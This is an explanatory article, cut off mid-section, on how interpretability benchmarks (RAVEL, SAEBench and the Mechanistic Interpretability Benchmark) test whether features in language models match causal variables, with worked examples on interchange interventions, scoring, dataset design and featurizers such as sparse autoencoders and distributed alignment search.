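# Testing whether language model features match concepts: the causal variable tests in SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

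## What a causal variable is and how a language model is tested for one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by identifying which numbers it computes between input and output and what those numbers represent. Much of this work studies language models, programs that continue a text by predicting its next piece. A model that completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" must represent the country somewhere in its internal state. Researchers want to know whether the model represents the country separately from the language, the continent and whatever else it has stored about Paris, or mixes them together.

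A causal variable is a piece of information, such as the country a city is in, that a model may compute and then use to produce its answer. To test for one, researchers change the part of the model's internal state that supposedly holds the variable and check whether the model's answers change accordingly. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provided a dataset and a scoring rule for this test, covering facts about cities, people and things. In 2025, two larger benchmark suites, SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), adopted the test.

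### Hidden vectors, neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, for each token. Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers. Most of the tests discussed here use the residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer at each token. Each layer's components contribute only by adding their results to this vector, so it is a natural place to look for a concept.

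*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) calls a single dimension of any hidden vector a neuron. Neurons are usually polysemantic, meaning that one neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often apply a featurizer to the hidden vector instead of looking for one neuron per concept. A featurizer is a function that maps a hidden vector to a new list of numbers, called features, and back again. Researchers need the map back because the next layer takes an ordinary hidden vector as input, even after they edit a feature.

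Researchers disagree about what a feature should be, and Mueller and colleagues deliberately leave the question open. A feature can be a neuron, in which case the featurizer does nothing. It can also be a direction in the space of hidden vectors, which a featurizer exposes by rotating the coordinates, or one unit of a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite hidden vectors as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its standard form. An encoder turns the hidden vector x into a longer list f, and a decoder turns f into an approximation x̂ of the original:

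f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

The W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. Each entry of f is a latent. Each latent owns one column of W_D, a direction in the space of hidden vectors, and adds that direction to x̂ in proportion to its activation. Training minimises a sum of two losses:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the hidden vector and its copy. The sparsity loss, ‖f‖₁, is the sum of all latent activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. The columns of W_D must keep a fixed length during training, because otherwise the network could reduce the sparsity loss by shrinking its activations and stretching the columns to compensate. The coefficient λ weights the sparsity loss against the reconstruction loss, so a higher λ leaves fewer latents active but makes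 the copy worse. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

This loss has no term for countries or languages. The training is unsupervised, so nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find, and researchers hope that sparsity alone will separate them. A low loss doesn't guarantee that it will. Karvonen and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token, which could reproduce every vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, yet explain nothing about any of them.

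A second difficulty is that the autoencoder's copy x̂ is never exactly x, and the difference, called the reconstruction error, may contain information the model depends on. Rotations avoid this problem because they can be undone exactly. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the less faithful the method is to the model under study.

### Why reading a concept from a vector is not enough

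The older way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden vector and predicts a label, such as the continent of the city in the prompt. If the probe does well on cities it was not trained on, the hidden vector contains information about continents.

A successful probe shows what an outsider can extract from the vector, but not whether the model uses it. The probe may rely on something correlated with the concept. For example, if a vector encodes the local language, a probe can often guess the continent from that alone. Even if the vector does encode the continent itself, later layers may not use the directions the probe found, and the probe's accuracy would be the same either way.

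For example, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe at layer 7 of Llama2-7B that correctly predicted the continent of unfamiliar cities 96% of the time. They also used a probe-based method to search for the directions whose removal most reduces a classifier's ability to recover the continent. When they copied the values along those directions from one city's representation to another's at layer 16, the model's answer switched to the new continent in only 21% of cases.

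The gap between the two numbers is suggestive at best, because they come from different layers and the researchers chose how many directions to copy using a score that also penalises side effects. But layer 16 did hold something that governs the answer, since a method trained directly on such swaps changed the continent there 86% of the time.

### One test, from Tokyo to Paris

To find out whether a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and let the model continue running. Suppose the researcher has a featurizer and a few features that are thought to represent a city's country. The test needs two prompts. The base input is the prompt the researcher wants answered, here "Paris is in the country of". The counterfactual input supplies replacement values for the features, and can be as simple as "Tokyo is a large city".

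1. Run the model on the Tokyo sentence and save the hidden vector at one chosen layer, at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run the model on the Paris prompt as far as the same layer, and take the hidden vector at the last token of "Paris". (Llama2-7B splits the word in two, so this is the token "is".)
3. Apply the featurizer to both vectors. In the list of features for Paris, overwrite the country features with their values from the Tokyo list, and leave all other features alone.
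4. Map the edited list back into a hidden vector, put it in the place of the original one, and let the model finish its computation.
5. Check the output. If the features hold the country and the model uses them, it should now be "Japan".

Suppose the featurizer turns the Paris vector into three features, (2, 5, 1), and the Tokyo vector into (7, 3, 4). The hypothesis is that the first feature holds the country. Replacing the first Paris value with the first Tokyo value gives (7, 5, 1), which should describe a city like Paris except that it is in Japan.

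To check the words "in every respect except", the researcher makes the same swap in another prompt, "People in Paris speak". The model should still output "French". If it outputs "Japanese", the swapped features encode the language as well as the country, so the researcher has found part of the model's representation of Tokyo but no separate variable for the country.

This demand is fair because the edit is made at the last token of the city's name. A model of this type computes each hidden vector from the current token and the ones before it. If a prompt opens with "Paris", the vector at that word can't depend on the question that follows, so a good edit to it must give the right result for every question. The model has probably also gathered its stored information about the city at that token.

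In step 3, an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on the base input while fixing some features to the values they have on the counterfactual input. Many papers call this activation patching, though that name also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. The values come from a real input because most values a feature could be set to never occur on any input, and the model's behaviour under them may be little evidence of how it normally works. Huang and colleagues use only values that the feature takes on some prompt.

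### From single swaps to an accuracy

The expected output is obvious in the Paris example, but a benchmark has to define it explicitly. It does this with a causal model, a small hypothetical algorithm, written as variables and rules, that predicts the output after any one variable changes. A rule computes each variable's value from other variables, and an intervention overrides that rule and sets the value by hand.

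Mueller and colleagues use a simple causal model for cities. It identifies the city and the attribute in question from the prompt. Three variables hold the city's country, continent and language, and an output rule returns the one the prompt asks about. If we set the country variable to "Japan" when the prompt is about Paris, the causal model returns "Japan" for a question about the country and "French" for one about the language.

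Now the researcher can run two interventions side by side. In the causal model, the country variable takes its value from the counterfactual input. In the language model, the features that supposedly match this variable take their values from the same input. If both give the same output, the pair counts as a success. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of successes over a dataset of input pairs:

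accuracy = (number of pairs on which the two outputs agree) / (number of pairs)

High accuracy means that, for this variable and these inputs, the causal model is a good summary of what the features do inside the language model. A single success is weak evidence, but the evidence gets stronger if the causal model and the language model keep agreeing across many cities and many wordings of the question.

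A low accuracy is harder to interpret. The method may have picked the wrong features, or the model may not contain the variable because it reaches its answers in a different way from the one hypothesized. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not implement their causal models exactly as specified. The test is therefore more reliable for comparing methods. If one method separates the country from the language in a given model and another fails to do so on the same pairs, a separation was possible and the second method missed it.

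### Cause, isolation and the floor of 50

Huang and colleagues keep the two halves of the Paris example apart and score each one. For a target attribute, say the country:

- The cause score is the share of swaps, among prompts that ask about the target attribute, after which the model outputs the counterfactual entity's value ("Japan").
- The isolation score is the share of swaps, among prompts that ask about some other attribute, after which the model still outputs the base entity's value ("French"). The researchers compute it for each of the other attributes and take the mean.
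- The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

MIB reports interchange intervention accuracy instead, but the two measures are closely related. Let p be the share of pairs in which the prompt asks about the target attribute. On those pairs the causal model returns the counterfactual entity's value, so the language model agrees with it exactly as often as the cause score says. On the remaining pairs the causal model returns the base entity's value, and the rate of agreement is the isolation score. Hence

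accuracy = p × cause + (1 − p) × isolation

If half of the pairs should change, p is ½, and the accuracy equals the disentanglement score, which is the average of cause and isolation. This also requires the prompts about other attributes to be spread evenly over those attributes, because the isolation score weights each attribute equally. Mueller and colleagues set p to ½ by having half of their base prompts for each variable ask about the attribute under intervention.

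A trivial method can get half marks on this test. A method that changes nothing never produces "Japan", so its cause score is 0, but it never changes "French" either, so its isolation score is 100. A method that replaces the whole hidden vector would ideally score 100 for cause and 0 for isolation, because every answer becomes the answer for Tokyo.

| What the method does | Cause | Isolation | Average |
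|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Swaps the whole vector | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Swaps the whole vector on a random half of the pairs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Swaps the target attribute and nothing else | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So 50 is the floor, and a score of 60 is much less impressive than it sounds. The average can be rewritten to make this plain. Let disturbance be 100 minus isolation, the rate at which other attributes go wrong. Then

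score = 50 + (cause − disturbance) / 2

A method's total score is the average of its cause and isolation scores, so it exceeds 50 only if the method changes the target more often than it disturbs the rest. Each point of difference between those two rates adds half a point. The probe-based swap of continents had a cause score of 21.0 and an isolation score of 89.4, so its disturbance rate was 10.6 and its total was 55.2. Isolation contributed 44.7 points of that total.

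The two kinds of pair must be balanced, because if only a fifth of the pairs were about the target attribute, a method that changed nothing would score 80.

A method can score below the floor of 50. In the experiments on Llama2-7B, swapping the whole vector scored 40.5 on unfamiliar entities and 39.5 on unfamiliar prompts, and some methods that do select features also scored below 50. A swap raises the cause score only if the model produces exactly the right new answer, whereas any wrong answer lowers the isolation score. An intervention that merely disrupts the model's answers therefore lowers the isolation score without raising the cause score.

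Swapping one vector may well have this effect because information about an entity may be spread over several tokens and layers, so the swap leaves the model with a mixture of Paris and Tokyo. In Mueller and colleagues' tests of the country variable in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, scores for the whole-vector swap also stayed around or below 50 when the counterfactual input was a sentence from Wikipedia.

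The model's own mistakes slightly lower the score of a method that does nothing. Llama2-7B answered between 94% and 97% of the RAVEL prompts correctly, depending on the type of entity, so such a method would score around 47 to 49 there instead of 50. Mueller and colleagues discard every pair on which the language model errs without any intervention, so doing nothing scores the full 50 in their test.

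All of this assumes that the two entities differ in every attribute. Paris and Lyon don't, since both are in France. The expected answer about the country is "France" whether or not the swap did anything, and the answer about the language stays "French" even if the whole vector is replaced. If a share s of the pairs agree on the target attribute, a method that changes nothing has a cause score of s instead of 0, and the floor rises by s/2. The cities in RAVEL fall into 158 countries but only six continents. Random pairs of cities would agree on the continent at least one time in six, which by itself would raise the score for doing nothing from 50 to about 58 or more. The effect for countries would probably be much smaller. Mueller and colleagues mention false positives from coinciding answers as a known nuisance. The figure of 50 is best treated as exact for pairs that differ in every attribute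 and slightly too low for any dataset that includes matching pairs.

The best attainable score is also not known in advance. A city's country determines its continent, so a perfect score for the country variable would require the model to represent Paris as being in Japan and also in Europe. Huang and colleagues chose pairs of attributes that are connected to different degrees. Country entails continent, while latitude and longitude are far less correlated but have the same range of possible answers. They acknowledge that some pairs may be inseparable in a given model, in which case no method could reach 100. They would count that as a discovery about how the model stores its knowledge, which seems right.

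### RAVEL and the two suites that adopted it

RAVEL stands for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models. The dataset has five types of entity: 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. Cities have six attributes (country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone), and the other types have four or five.

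Some prompts are written to elicit an attribute, either in a plain sentence or in a structured data format that may have appeared in the model's training data. Others are Wikipedia sentences that mention the entity without requesting an attribute. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept 2,800 entities for which the model answered reliably, because a swap reveals little about how a model retrieves a fact it hasn't learned.

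They also split the data in two ways. In the Entity setting, a method trains on some entities and is tested on new ones. In the Context setting, it is tested on the same entities in prompts with new wording. A linear probe for the year a laureate won the prize was right 100% of the time for people it had trained on and 8% of the time for others, so it had evidently learned to recognize the people rather than the year.

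RAVEL was created to compare existing methods. Before it, most methods had been presented with their own demonstrations, and nobody had used the same data to measure how well each one isolates a concept. SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark adopted the test in 2025 for different reasons.

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare sparse autoencoders. Researchers had judged new designs mainly by how well they reconstruct hidden vectors at a given sparsity, which is close to what training already optimizes. SAEBench adds measures that relate more directly to what people want from an autoencoder. It has eight measures in total, including the RAVEL test. Karvonen and colleagues applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, all trained on the same data so that differences in score would reflect the design.

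MIB comes from a larger group under Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe. Geiger and Jing Huang had both worked on RAVEL. The group argued that researchers usually evaluate new interpretability methods with tests they designed themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether the field is making progress. MIB's causal variable track accepts any method that supplies an invertible featurizer and a choice of features. It compares autoencoders with neurons, principal components (the directions along which hidden vectors vary most) and directions that a supervised method has learned for the purpose. Its tasks include city attributes and the carried one in two-digit addition. MIB has a separate circuit track, which scores methods for finding the components and connections that a model relies on to perform a whole task.

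## Stating the variable and building the input pairs

To test whether a language model carries the one when it adds, researchers need a causal model with a variable for the carry, and pairs of inputs on which changing that variable has a predictable effect on the answer. MIB supplies both for five tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose addition and indirect object identification (working out which of two people receives something) because researchers had already studied them extensively. They also chose two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had studied these less. The fifth task uses the city attributes from RAVEL.

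Choosing the pairs deserves as much care as choosing the variable. If two hypotheses predict the same output on every pair, testing on those pairs cannot show which one is right.

### The carried one

An addition prompt might read "What is the sum of 17 and 25?" The causal model solves it the way children learn to at school. Let a and c be the tens digits of the two numbers, and b and d the ones digits. Then

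carry = 1 if b + d ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

last digit of the answer = last digit of b + d

rest of the answer = a + c + carry

For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens digits and the carry add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42.

If the counterfactual input is 30 + 47, its ones digits add up to 7, so its carry is 0. The intervention runs the causal model on 17 + 25 but sets the carry to 0. The last digit is still 2, because it comes from the ones digits, not the carry. The tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the expected output is 32.

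That is the answer of a pupil who forgot to carry, and it is wrong for both problems. This makes it a good target, because a language model is unlikely to produce 32 here unless the intervention has changed the carry and little else. Other outputs would suggest that the swapped features hold something different:

| What the swapped features hold | Output for 17 + 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 42 |
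| The carry alone | 32 |
| The carry and the last digit | 37 |
| The first digit of the answer | 72 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

Interchange intervention accuracy counts every output except 32 as a failure. Researchers can learn more from reading the wrong answers than from the score alone.

The test's difficulty depends on how often the two problems in a pair have different carries. Of the 100 possible combinations of two ones digits, 45 produce a carry. If the digits are random, two problems differ in their carry with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, or about half the time. On the remaining pairs, copying the carry changes nothing and the expected output is still 42. A method that does nothing would score about 50 on random pairs, but 0 on a set in which every pair has different carries. The files of the official dataset, mib-bench's *arithmetic_addition*, include the operands, so researchers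 can recompute the carries and count the pairs that differ.

### Position or letter in multiple-choice questions

In MCQA, the simpler of the two multiple-choice tasks, the prompt contains everything needed to answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open competition built on MIB, gives an example in which the prompt says that a box is brown and asks what color a box is. The choices are A for gray, B for black, C for white and D for brown, so the model should answer "D".

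The causal model first finds the position of the correct choice in the list, here the fourth, and then looks up the letter printed at that position. This gives two variables to test, the answer position and the answer token (the letter).

The position of the correct choice and its answer token normally go together, so a researcher who sees the model answer "D" can't tell which of them a set of features encodes. A suitable counterfactual input can separate them. For example, the input might state that a pen is red and label the choices K for blue, R for red, T for green and W for pink. The correct choice is then in second position, and its answer token is "R".

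If we copy the position, the causal model looks up the second letter in the base prompt and returns "B". If we copy the answer token, it returns "R", which isn't among the base prompt's choices. The same swap in the language model should produce "B" if the features hold the position, "R" if they hold the letter, and "D" if the model doesn't use them.

This works because the counterfactual input changes both the position of the correct choice and the letters. Changing only one of them is less informative:

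| What differs from the base input | Output if position changes | Output if token changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice is second, letters still A to D | B | B |
| Correct choice still fourth, letters now K, R, T, W | D | W |
| Correct choice is second, letters now K, R, T, W | B | R |

If the letters stay the same, both hypotheses predict "B", so a perfect score would support them equally. If the letters change but the position doesn't, the predictions differ, but the position hypothesis predicts "D", which the model also outputs if the swap has no effect. The two hypotheses predict outputs that differ from each other and from the original answer only when both the letters and the position change.

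The other multiple-choice task uses the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions. Arad and colleagues describe an Easy and a Challenge subset, which MIB keeps separate because models do much worse on the Challenge subset. The causal variable track uses the Easy subset with the same two variables. The language model now has to know some science to find the correct choice, but the causal model takes the position of that choice as given and describes only what happens afterward. A high score on ARC would therefore show that the language model handles the position and the letter in the hypothesized way when the questions are harder, but would not explain its knowledge of science.

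### Two clues to the same name

Indirect object identification uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". The causal model finds the subject, which is the name that occurs twice, and favors the other name.

The model can keep track of the subject by representing its identity ("John") or its position (the second of the two names at the start). Either is enough to rule out John, and a model may use both. MIB treats them as separate variables.

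Swapping the two opening names gives a counterfactual input that changes the subject's position but not its identity. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", the subject is still John, but his name now comes first. If we copy that position into the original sentence, the position indicates that the first name, Mary, is the subject, while the identity still indicates John.

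What should the model answer? That depends on how much weight it gives each clue, so a causal model that only names a winner is too crude. It can instead predict how strongly the language model prefers one name, measured by the difference between the scores it assigns to the two:

score for Mary − score for John = p + q

Here p and q are the contributions of position and identity to the model's preference for Mary when both clues point to John as the subject. Reversing the position clue changes that preference from p + q to −p + q. If p is 1 and q is 2, the preference falls from 3 to 1, but the model still answers "Mary". A researcher who checked only the answer would conclude that the intervention had no effect, although it changed the preference exactly as the hypothesis predicted.

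Interchange intervention accuracy, which Mueller and colleagues typically use, counts matching answers, so it can't measure this kind of change. When the prediction is a number, researchers measure how far the actual difference in scores is from the predicted one, and a smaller error is better. The causal model has to be more specific for this test, because researchers must estimate p and q beforehand, and a poor estimate would make good features score badly.

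### Cities that answer a different question

For city attributes, the expected output can be looked up. The RAVEL records from Huang and colleagues list each city's attributes, so Seattle's record contains "North America", "United States" and "English", along with its coordinates and timezone. Each prompt template also has a label for the attribute it queries, which is empty if it queries none. A program can use the records and labels to determine whether a swap should change the answer and what the new answer should be.

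MIB uses only the cities, and only three of their attributes: country, continent and language. Half of its counterfactual prompts ask about an attribute other than the target, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that contain a city. Half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute, so leaving the model unchanged scores 50.

*mib ravel*, apparently an early draft of the dataset, shows what such pairs look like. One of its base prompts asks for the country of Guaranda, a city in Ecuador. The counterfactual prompts listed with it include "The official language of Lucknow is" and a sentence about a stadium in Mopti, Mali. If the target attribute is the country, the expected outputs are as follows:

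| Base prompt asks about | Counterfactual prompt | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranda's country | Question about Lucknow's language | India |
| Guaranda's country | Sentence about a stadium in Mopti | Mali |
| Guaranda's language | Question about Lucknow's language | Spanish |
| Guaranda's continent | Sentence about a stadium in Mopti | South America |

The prompt about Lucknow is designed to elicit the language, so the method has to find the city's country in a run where the prompt doesn't call for it. If the prompt elicited the country, the model might already be preparing to output "India", and a method could score well by copying this prepared answer without finding any general representation of the country. Here the prepared answer is "Hindi", so copying it would be a mistake.

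In "The official language of Lucknow is", the question comes before the city, so the hidden vector at "Lucknow" may already reflect that the prompt is about languages. A method trained only on such prompts could learn features that mix the city with the question. The Wikipedia sentence about the stadium contains no question. It names Mali only after "Mopti", so the hidden vector at "Mopti" can't depend on that word, and the model must supply the country from memory.

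MIB's test is narrower than the original because it uses fewer attributes. Huang and colleagues also included attributes with weaker connections, such as timezone, which predicts a city's country without strictly determining it. MIB keeps three closely related attributes, so a low score could come from the choice of attributes as much as from the method. The original mix would make these two causes easier to distinguish.

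### Which inputs count

Researchers discard inputs the model gets wrong without any intervention, because they can learn little from a swap on a task the model can't do. Huang and colleagues give another reason: interpretability methods might treat a model's wrong answers differently, which could distort a comparison between the methods.

MIB covers four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They range from 117 million to 8 billion parameters. Arad and colleagues follow the original benchmark in using only combinations of model and task where the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

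The filter can still remove a lot of data. If a model has 75% accuracy and its mistakes on the two prompts are independent, it answers both correctly in only 56% of pairs. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative. For example, if a model makes more mistakes on additions with a carry, the filter will remove more of them. Scores after filtering describe how the model works when it answers correctly. The filter also keeps different pairs for different models, so a higher score for Gemma than for Llama doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma represents the variable more cleanly.

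MIB also fixes the pairings by assigning each base input its counterfactual inputs in advance. Every method therefore uses the same pairs, so none can score higher by drawing easier ones. However, one thousand inputs allow 999,000 ordered pairs, and a fixed assignment uses only a tiny part of them. If the assigned pairs share some quirk, every method is trained or tested on pairs with that quirk, and nobody will notice it from the scores alone.

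Arad and colleagues list the following numbers of examples for the tasks discussed here:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARC (Easy) | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | not listed separately |

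Researchers use the training set to find features and the validation set to choose settings, such as how many features to swap. The public test set lets them check their progress quickly. They can't see the private test set, so they have to upload their featurizer to MIB's website to get a score on it. This protects against overfitting to the public test set, which can happen when someone tries fifty versions of a method on it and reports the best one.

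For indirect object identification, the private set also contains names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test data. A featurizer that has only learned to recognize particular names should do worse on it. But because the set is private, nobody outside the project can look at individual errors to see why a method failed, as one could with the wrong sums above.

The dataset sizes are very uneven. mib-bench cut the addition test set to 1,000 randomly selected examples, which is still plenty. The MCQA test set has only 50, so a single example changes the score by two percentage points. MCQA also gives a supervised method just 110 examples for learning the answer position, compared with 100,000 training examples for RAVEL.

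### Where to look, and what a failure means

The causal model specifies what the variable does but not where the language model represents it. A model with 32 layers has 640 residual stream vectors for a prompt of 20 tokens, and a supervised method would need separate training for each. MIB lets researchers submit one hidden vector per layer, with a featurizer and a choice of features, but they still have to decide which token to use.

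The order of the tokens narrows down which hidden vectors could hold the variable, since each vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones. In "What is the sum of 17 and 25?", no vector before the second number can hold the carry. In the question about the box, the vector at the letter B can't hold the answer position, because the correct choice could still be the second, third or fourth. The subject of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" becomes clear only at the second "John". For cities, the last token of the name is an obvious candidate, though the model may move the attribute to the end of the prompt before answering.

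These reasons to look in certain places don't guarantee that the variable is there. If a method never gets the model to output 32, the model may have no carry variable. It could estimate the sum in one place, work out the last digit in another, and combine the two without ever representing a carried one. In that case no featurizer could succeed, because the causal model would be wrong.

The model may also store the variable somewhere else, or in several places at once. Swapping the whole hidden vector is a partial check. If the model still answers 42 after that, swapping a few features of the same vector is unlikely to help, and the researcher should try another token or layer. But if the model stores the carry in two places, changing either copy alone could have little effect.

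Finally, the researcher may have the right vector but the wrong kind of features. A carry that lies along a single direction will look like a mixture if the method can swap only whole neurons. A featurizer that can only rotate the vector may miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly. Some evidence that this matters in practice comes from Arad and colleagues, who report that the one team that entered the causal variable track of their competition achieved significant gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear featurizers. The models and tasks were the same, so at least some of the earlier shortfall was due to the featurizers.

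If every available method fails to find the variable, it becomes more plausible that the language model lacks it, but another method may still find it. It is more productive to write down a rival causal model and test it on the same pairs. For instance, if swapping a set of features in 17 + 25 keeps producing 37, those features probably hold the total of the ones digits, and a causal model with that total as its variable would predict the result.

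## Turning a hidden vector into features and choosing which to swap

After choosing the input pairs, a researcher must decide how to turn the hidden vector into features and which features to swap. The methods the benchmarks compare differ mainly in how much information about the causal variable they use to make these two decisions.

Most of the methods make the same kind of edit. They select some directions in the space of hidden vectors, measure how far the counterfactual vector lies from the base vector along those directions, and shift the base vector by that amount:

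h′ = h_b + RᵀR(h_c − h_b)

Here h_b and h_c are the hidden vectors on the base and counterfactual inputs, and h′ is the edited vector that goes back into the model. The rows of the matrix R are the selected directions, and they are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Multiplying the difference h_c − h_b by R gives its coordinates along the selected directions, and multiplying by Rᵀ turns those coordinates back into a vector. The edit doesn't change the part of h_b that is perpendicular to every row.

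If R has as many rows as the vector has dimensions, the formula swaps the whole vector (h′ = h_c). To swap neurons, the researcher uses rows with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With principal component analysis (PCA), the rows are the directions along which the hidden vectors vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rows by trying out swaps during training. Autoencoder latents need a different formula because their directions aren't perpendicular.

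### A concept that no single neuron holds

Suppose a hidden vector has only two neurons, and the model stores a city's country as their sum and its language as their difference. The country then lies along the direction (1, 1)/√2, and the language lies along the perpendicular direction. The base vector is (2, 0) and the counterfactual vector is (0, 4).

In this case R has the single row (1, 1)/√2. The two vectors differ by (−2, 4), and the coordinate of that difference along the row is (−2 + 4)/√2 = √2. Multiplying the row by √2 gives (1, 1), so

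h′ = (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1)

The sum is now 4, as on the counterfactual input, and the difference is still 2, as on the base input. No choice of neurons achieves this:

| What the researcher swaps | Result | Sum (should be 4) | Difference (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| First neuron | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second neuron | (2, 4) | 6 | −2 |
| Both neurons | (0, 4) | 4 | −4 |
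| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |

Swapping one neuron produces a sum that neither input has. Swapping both gets the country right but brings the language along.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS with a small network that has this problem. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two. The output layer adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

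On the input (0, 1), the neurons have values −0.34 and 0.94. To make the network treat the first input as 1, a researcher might copy the first neuron's value from a run on (1, 1), where it is 0.60. The output is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "false". If the researcher undoes the rotation before swapping, each input has its own dimension and every swap has the expected effect. Someone who tested only neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent its two inputs separately.

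### What each method learns from

DAS learns its directions from the same kind of swap that the benchmark later uses for scoring. The researcher starts with random directions, performs the swap on a training pair, and compares the model's answer with the one that the causal model predicts:

loss = CE(output of the language model after the swap, expected output)

CE stands for cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the expected answer a high probability. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, then adjusts R a little to reduce the loss. The language model stays fixed, so training changes only the choice of directions.

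This procedure determines the space that the rows of R span, but not the individual rows. Rotating the rows within that space doesn't change RᵀR, and therefore doesn't change any swap, so a single row has no meaning on its own.

The researcher has to choose the number of rows, k. In Llama2-7B, whose hidden vectors have 4,096 dimensions, Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 rows and kept the number that scored best on held-out data. For most attributes this was 512 or 2,048. Mueller and colleagues relied on these experiments when they set k to one eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for MIB's city attributes. For the carried one in addition problems, they set k to 16, though this variable has only two possible values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search for k with a mask learned along with the rotation.

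A large k doesn't necessarily mean that the concept uses k directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the transformed vector as one block of coordinates per causal variable plus a leftover block for activity that has no effect on behavior. (The transformation there can be any trainable invertible function, not just a rotation.) R can include directions from the leftover block without changing any answer, so the loss doesn't penalize including them.

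Even perfect accuracy does not show what the swapped space contains. Geiger and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and DAS found directions that behaved exactly like a variable for entailment. Further analysis showed that those directions held the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the accuracy was the same as if the model had stored the relation itself. In another network, which compared two pairs of objects for equality, the directions could not be split into the identities of the individual objects, so that network had apparently computed the relation and stored only that.

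The probe-based method in the RAVEL experiments, called a relaxed linear adversarial probe, makes the same edit as DAS but learns its directions from attribute labels. It trains a classifier θ and a set of directions W against each other:

min over θ, max over W: CE(θᵀ(I − WᵀW)h, attribute of the entity)

The expression (I − WᵀW)h is the hidden vector with its components along the rows of W removed. Training adjusts θ to predict the attribute from what remains, and adjusts W to make that prediction as bad as possible. Huang and colleagues then replace R with W. The method uses no information about how a swap affects the language model, so it has the same weakness as ordinary probes.

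PCA and sparse autoencoders learn features from hidden vectors alone, so the researcher needs a separate procedure to select the features related to countries. In the RAVEL experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They then swapped the features whose weights exceeded a threshold. Like any probe, this classifier can select features that predict the attribute but that the model doesn't use.

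| Method | What the features come from | What selects the features to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | No training | Nothing, since all are swapped |
| Neurons | No training | A mask trained on swaps |
| PCA | Hidden vectors | A classifier (RAVEL, 2024) or a mask (MIB) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden vectors | A classifier (RAVEL, 2024) or a mask (SAEBench, MIB) |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | No separate selection |
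| DAS | Swaps with known expected answers | No separate selection |

An autoencoder is therefore only partly unsupervised. Its latents are learned without supervision, but selecting among them with a mask uses the same information about expected answers as DAS does.

### Learning which features to swap

A binary mask is a list of switches, one per feature. A switch at 1 takes the feature's value from the counterfactual input, and a switch at 0 keeps the base value. With thousands of features there are far too many combinations to try, and gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is either on or off. Differential binary masking (DBM) solves this by letting the switches take intermediate values during training:

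f′ = (1 − s) ∘ f_b + s ∘ f_c, where s = σ(m/T)

Here f_b and f_c are the features on the two inputs, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Each feature has an adjustable number m. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = ½, and the temperature T controls how sharp this mapping is.

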